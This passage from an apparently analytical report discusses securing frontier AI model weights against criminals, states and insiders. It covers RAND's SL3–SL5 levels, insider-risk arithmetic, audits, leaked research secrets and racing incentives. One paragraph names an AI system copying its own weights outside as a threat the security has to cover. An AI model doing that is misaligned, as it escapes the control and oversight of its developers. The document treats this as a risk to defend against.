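| Who tests the defences | An elite outside team that can see the design and code | People with experience of intelligence agencies, who try to steal the weights | The same, plus a search for unknown flaws |

A large company could reach SL3 without becoming a different kind of organisation. It would have to watch its staff more closely and check its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners, but many banks and defence suppliers follow similar rules.

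SL4 demands much more. A developer can no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the most sensitive points, so it may have to redesign its data centres. Its security team must be able to overrule people who want to move faster, and it must vet its investors and occasionally test its employees' integrity. It also needs the processors described earlier that keep weights encrypted while in use. The experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that these processors were a strategic next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production.

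At SL5, even people with approved access may not carry large amounts of data out of the room where the weights are. The developer or an extremely reliable supplier must make the software and hardware. If a system breaks, engineers may not connect an outside device to diagnose it, even if customers are waiting.

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It did not think that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect a system connected to the internet from a determined, capable state. A model that serves customers needs an internet connection, so RAND recommended new hardware that would hold the weights and let other machines do nothing except request calculations. It also expected developers to need help from the national security community. That seems right, because a company cannot give its staff government security clearances or learn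 on its own how foreign intelligence services operate.

RAND expected some of the SL5 work to take years. It generally advised developers to finish one level before starting the next, because cost and effort rise steeply with each level. But a developer that has to move up several levels in a few years should start the slowest parts of the higher levels immediately. A company at SL3 whose next model will need SL4 is in that position. If SL4 requires changes to its data centres, it is unlikely to finish them during a single training run.

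### Work on SL5 since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, is the most direct attempt to make SL5 possible. Thiergart (2025), one of its two leaders, said in the talk *Security* that it aims to enable American AI companies to deploy SL5 within three years, by about May 2028. Each company would still have to choose to do so.

The talk covered unsolved problems more than results. Thiergart did not know whether a model at SL5 could serve customers at all. She thought that companies would have to make their systems radically simpler, since every extra component gives attackers another way in. They would also need substitutes for some of the government's usual methods, because official clearances take too long for the industry, many of its engineers are not American citizens, and few want to move to a data centre in the desert.

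The new hardware has been slow to arrive. The 2026 rankings by Gekker and colleagues still listed a tamper-proof module for weights as something to "design and build", two years after RAND had recommended one. Developers' overall security also seems to have risen slowly. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. In December 2026 the Financial Times' sources put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. Both ratings are informal and may not measure the same thing, but they suggest that a leading company takes about a year and a half to rise one level. At that pace, it would reach SL5 around the end of 2029, though the last levels are the hardest and could take longer.

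### Can any system keep out a state?

RAND's experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 should contain and disagreed more at each level above. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. Others thought no system could do much to hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, while others considered that unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

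States have broken into intelligence agencies that spend far more on security than SL3 requires, which is hard to reconcile with the optimistic view. The pessimists have better evidence that someone could get in, but the exit condition is about how likely it is that someone will, and that also depends on how often a state would try.

Suppose nothing can stop a top-priority operation, but there is only a 5% chance each year that a leading state would use one of its few such operations on this developer. The chance of theft by such an operation is then at most 5% a year. That may be acceptable for a model in the top row of the first table, but it is too high for one in the middle row at any of the three exposure periods. For the best model in the world, 5% is probably an underestimate.

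So the conclusion holds even if the pessimists are partly wrong. With today's defences, a developer could argue that the trigger should lapse for a model that is dangerous mainly in the hands of criminals, but it has no good argument for letting the trigger lapse for a model that a leading state would go to great lengths to steal.

### Why a high level may not be enough

RAND's lists describe what would probably have stopped each class of attacker in 2024, and AI has made attackers stronger since. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said someone had used OpenAI's o3 to find an unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system, which she called a milestone. Astra showed much greater hacking ability in OpenAI's 2026 tests, described earlier. A developer that has done everything on the SL3 list may therefore no longer be safe from the criminals SL3 is supposed to stop.

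Google DeepMind deals with this by tying its levels to RAND's goals instead of RAND's lists of measures, so the required defences rise as attackers improve, without anyone rewriting the policy. But goals are much harder to check, because an outsider can more easily see whether a company has two independent layers of security than whether those layers would stop a criminal syndicate.

The model itself may be one of the attackers. Thiergart and Google DeepMind both say security has to cover an AI system that copies its own weights to the outside. The developer should include this threat in $G$, particularly for a model that staff use for long, unsupervised tasks.

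Human insiders remain at every level. RAND asks for two, four and eight independent layers because an attacker then has to defeat all of them. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each layer, two layers cut the chance of theft to 1%, and four cut it to 0.01%. But someone with enough authority may be able to get past every layer at once. If the chance of that is $c$, the chance of getting through one layer is $f$, and there are $n$ layers, the chance of theft is

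$$c + (1-c)f^n$$

With $c$ at 1% and $f$ at 10%, the risk is 2.0% with two layers, 1.01% with four and 1.00% with eight. Beyond four layers, almost all the risk comes from the insider. A developer in that position should limit what its most trusted people can do before it builds a fifth layer.

Anthropic recognises this at its threshold for automated research, where it recommends controls that would stop even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, from causing catastrophic harm. No developer has publicly shown that it can do this. It is usually difficult because someone has to be able to change the controls. A developer can require people in separate departments to agree to any change, which lowers $c$ but not to zero.

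### Leaked research secrets

A rival may not need the weights if it can learn how the developer made them. Research secrets are the methods that make training cheaper or models better, and some are as simple as a few lines of code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to obtain these secrets, compared with 38 for weights, and defines five levels of protection to match RAND's five classes of attacker.

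Secrets are harder to protect than weights because they are in more places. A two-terabyte file of weights can stay on a few guarded machines, but an idea is also in documents, messages and the heads of everyone who worked on it. Limiting outgoing data doesn't stop an engineer from explaining an idea in conversation. The experts in the study thought that human sources were a highly feasible route even for the weakest attackers, and they counted employees who accidentally give something away at a conference as part of that route. Thiergart also cites a case of deliberate theft, in which a Google engineer left with over 500 documents about chip design.

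Leaked training methods could save a rival a lot of money. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival two years behind on methods would need $2^{24/8} = 8$ times as much computing power to match the developer's model. If the model cost $80 million to train, the rival would have to spend about $640 million, or $80 million if someone gave it all the missing methods. The real saving would be smaller, since many of the methods are public and a rival needs skilled people to use the others.

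Leaked secrets would not help most criminals, who cannot afford the training run. A state could use them, but only after months of work that might fail. Strong protection for the weights is therefore worth having even if the secrets leak. But a developer whose secrets leak should shorten its estimate of the exposure period, because a rival will catch up sooner.

The leak also affects which precautions the developer may drop. If another country can build an equally dangerous model from stolen methods, defenders need time to prepare, however well the developer guards its own weights. A developer that meets the exit condition should still tell the government what the model can do and help defenders fix their systems.

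The lower levels of protection for secrets mostly require good practice, such as classifying documents and dividing networks. At the top two levels, a developer would need shielded rooms and government-standard vetting, and would have to restrict its researchers' travel and conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some of this may require government help. They also accept that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and only level 2 on secrets. A state thief would then probably target the secrets.

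### What an outside audit would need

Developers mostly judge their own security. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the stronger security level but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. OpenAI's "High" controls include third-party audits, summarised publicly, that check the company against the relevant standards and the threats it has identified. Anthropic's yearly outside review covers whether the company followed its own procedures, so a company with poor security could still pass if its paperwork was good.

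An auditor judging a claim to have met the exit condition would have to see the systems, including those of cloud providers, and talk to the people who run them. The auditor would also need a fixed standard. RAND warns that its benchmarks are not a compliance regime, so someone would have to turn them into one and update it as attackers improve.

The audit should include attempts to steal a decoy file of the same size as the weights, some of them starting from an ordinary employee's access. RAND's SL3 already calls for testing by well-funded outside attackers who can see the design and code. But such tests cannot prove much on their own. By the same arithmetic as for the record of known thefts, testers would need 299 failed attempts in a row to show, at 95% confidence, that an attempt has less than a 1% chance of success. A serious attempt by an elite team takes weeks or months, so no auditor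 could run that many.

Independent layers of security are easier to verify because an auditor can test them one at a time. If 29 attempts to break a layer all fail, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it stops at least nine attacks in ten. If two layers both pass this test and nothing defeats them together, the auditor can be about 90% confident that an attack has at most a 1% chance of getting through both. The auditor also has to look for anything that could defeat both layers, such as a shared administrator, a shared supplier or a person who can switch off both.

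The auditors' independence matters as much as their skill. For its risk reports, Anthropic requires outside reviewers who have no financial interest in the company and whose success does not depend entirely on firms like it. It asks them to publish their comments within 30 days and allows them to criticise the company openly. The same terms would suit a security audit, except that publishing the full report would help thieves. The auditor could instead publish the security level, the date, the systems covered and the number of serious weaknesses still open, and send the details to the board and a government agency. The rating should expire after a year at most, and sooner if the company trains a much stronger model.

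### Security, speed and racing

Strict security slows a developer down, and a developer that falls behind may lose its influence over how others behave. Suppose a company leads its rival by six months and both take a year to build each new generation of model. If strict security makes the company take 15 months instead, it loses three months of its lead with each generation and has none left after two.

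If the chance of theft is 10% a year, it is about 12% over those 15 months. If a theft wipes out the whole lead, the expected loss is about three weeks per generation, compared with three months from the security. A company that cared only about staying ahead would accept the risk of theft. A smaller slowdown or a more determined thief would change the result, but the example helps explain why companies tend to stop at the level that keeps criminals out. They bear the whole burden of better security, while most of the harm from a catastrophic attack would fall on other people.

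This is the same collective-action problem, and it is a good reason to require the same security level of every leading developer. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor that greatly reduces an important risk at a cost Anthropic could also bear, though it will not necessarily delay its models to do so. If other developers made the same promise, a cheaper way of protecting weights developed by one company could spread to the others without a law requiring it.

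Security may also affect how hard rivals race. A government that can neither steal a rival's model nor see into its isolated data centres may assume the worst and speed up its own work. It may also try sabotage. Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to grow steeply as AI takes over more of the research and the gap between the leaders closes, which she gives as a reason to protect American companies even if China catches up.

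Weak security encourages racing too, because a developer that expects to lose its lead to thieves has less reason to use any of that lead for testing. This effect seems the stronger of the two, though nobody has measured either. A leader with good security can choose to slow down and can still tell its rivals what its models can do, but if its security is poor, slowing down may only give thieves more time.

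### Attackers bound by a shared safety regime

Anthropic proposes an exception that could lower the required security level. At the thresholds for new weapons and automated research, developers would have to defend only against the strongest plausible attackers "not bound by a credible governance regime" that enforces the industry-wide recommendations. In its section on automated research, Anthropic adds that members of such a regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights.

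In the formula for expected harm, a regime that requires safeguards reduces the share $s$ of the harm that a member would do with stolen weights, because the member would run the stolen model under the same rules as its own. It does not reduce the chance $p$ that a member steals them. If the regime works, the main danger from a theft by a member is that the weights then leak from the thief. Suppose the developer's defences leave a 1% yearly chance that criminals get in, but the member keeps its copy on systems with a 5% chance. Criminals then have about a 6% yearly chance of getting the model from one place or the other. The exception therefore makes sense only if members must meet the same standard of security.

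A member that steals weights has shown that it will break rules in secret, so others cannot rely much on its promise to use them safely unless someone can check. Anthropic suggests that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether each case is good enough, and that countries harmonise their standards. To support the exception, the regime would also have to cover intelligence services and military laboratories, which are the most likely thieves. Inspectors would need a list of each member's models and access to its large data centres. If developers had watermarked their weights, inspectors could use the watermarks to look for stolen copies.

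Inspectors have a reasonable chance of noticing a large training run, which uses thousands of chips in one place, but little chance of finding a stolen model that someone is only running. The two-terabyte model in the earlier example fits on two servers. The exception is therefore hard to defend for biological weapons, where a few experts with one copy might be enough. It is easier to defend for automated AI research, because Google DeepMind notes that a thief would need adequate computing power to turn such a model into much more powerful ones, and inspectors could look for that computing power.
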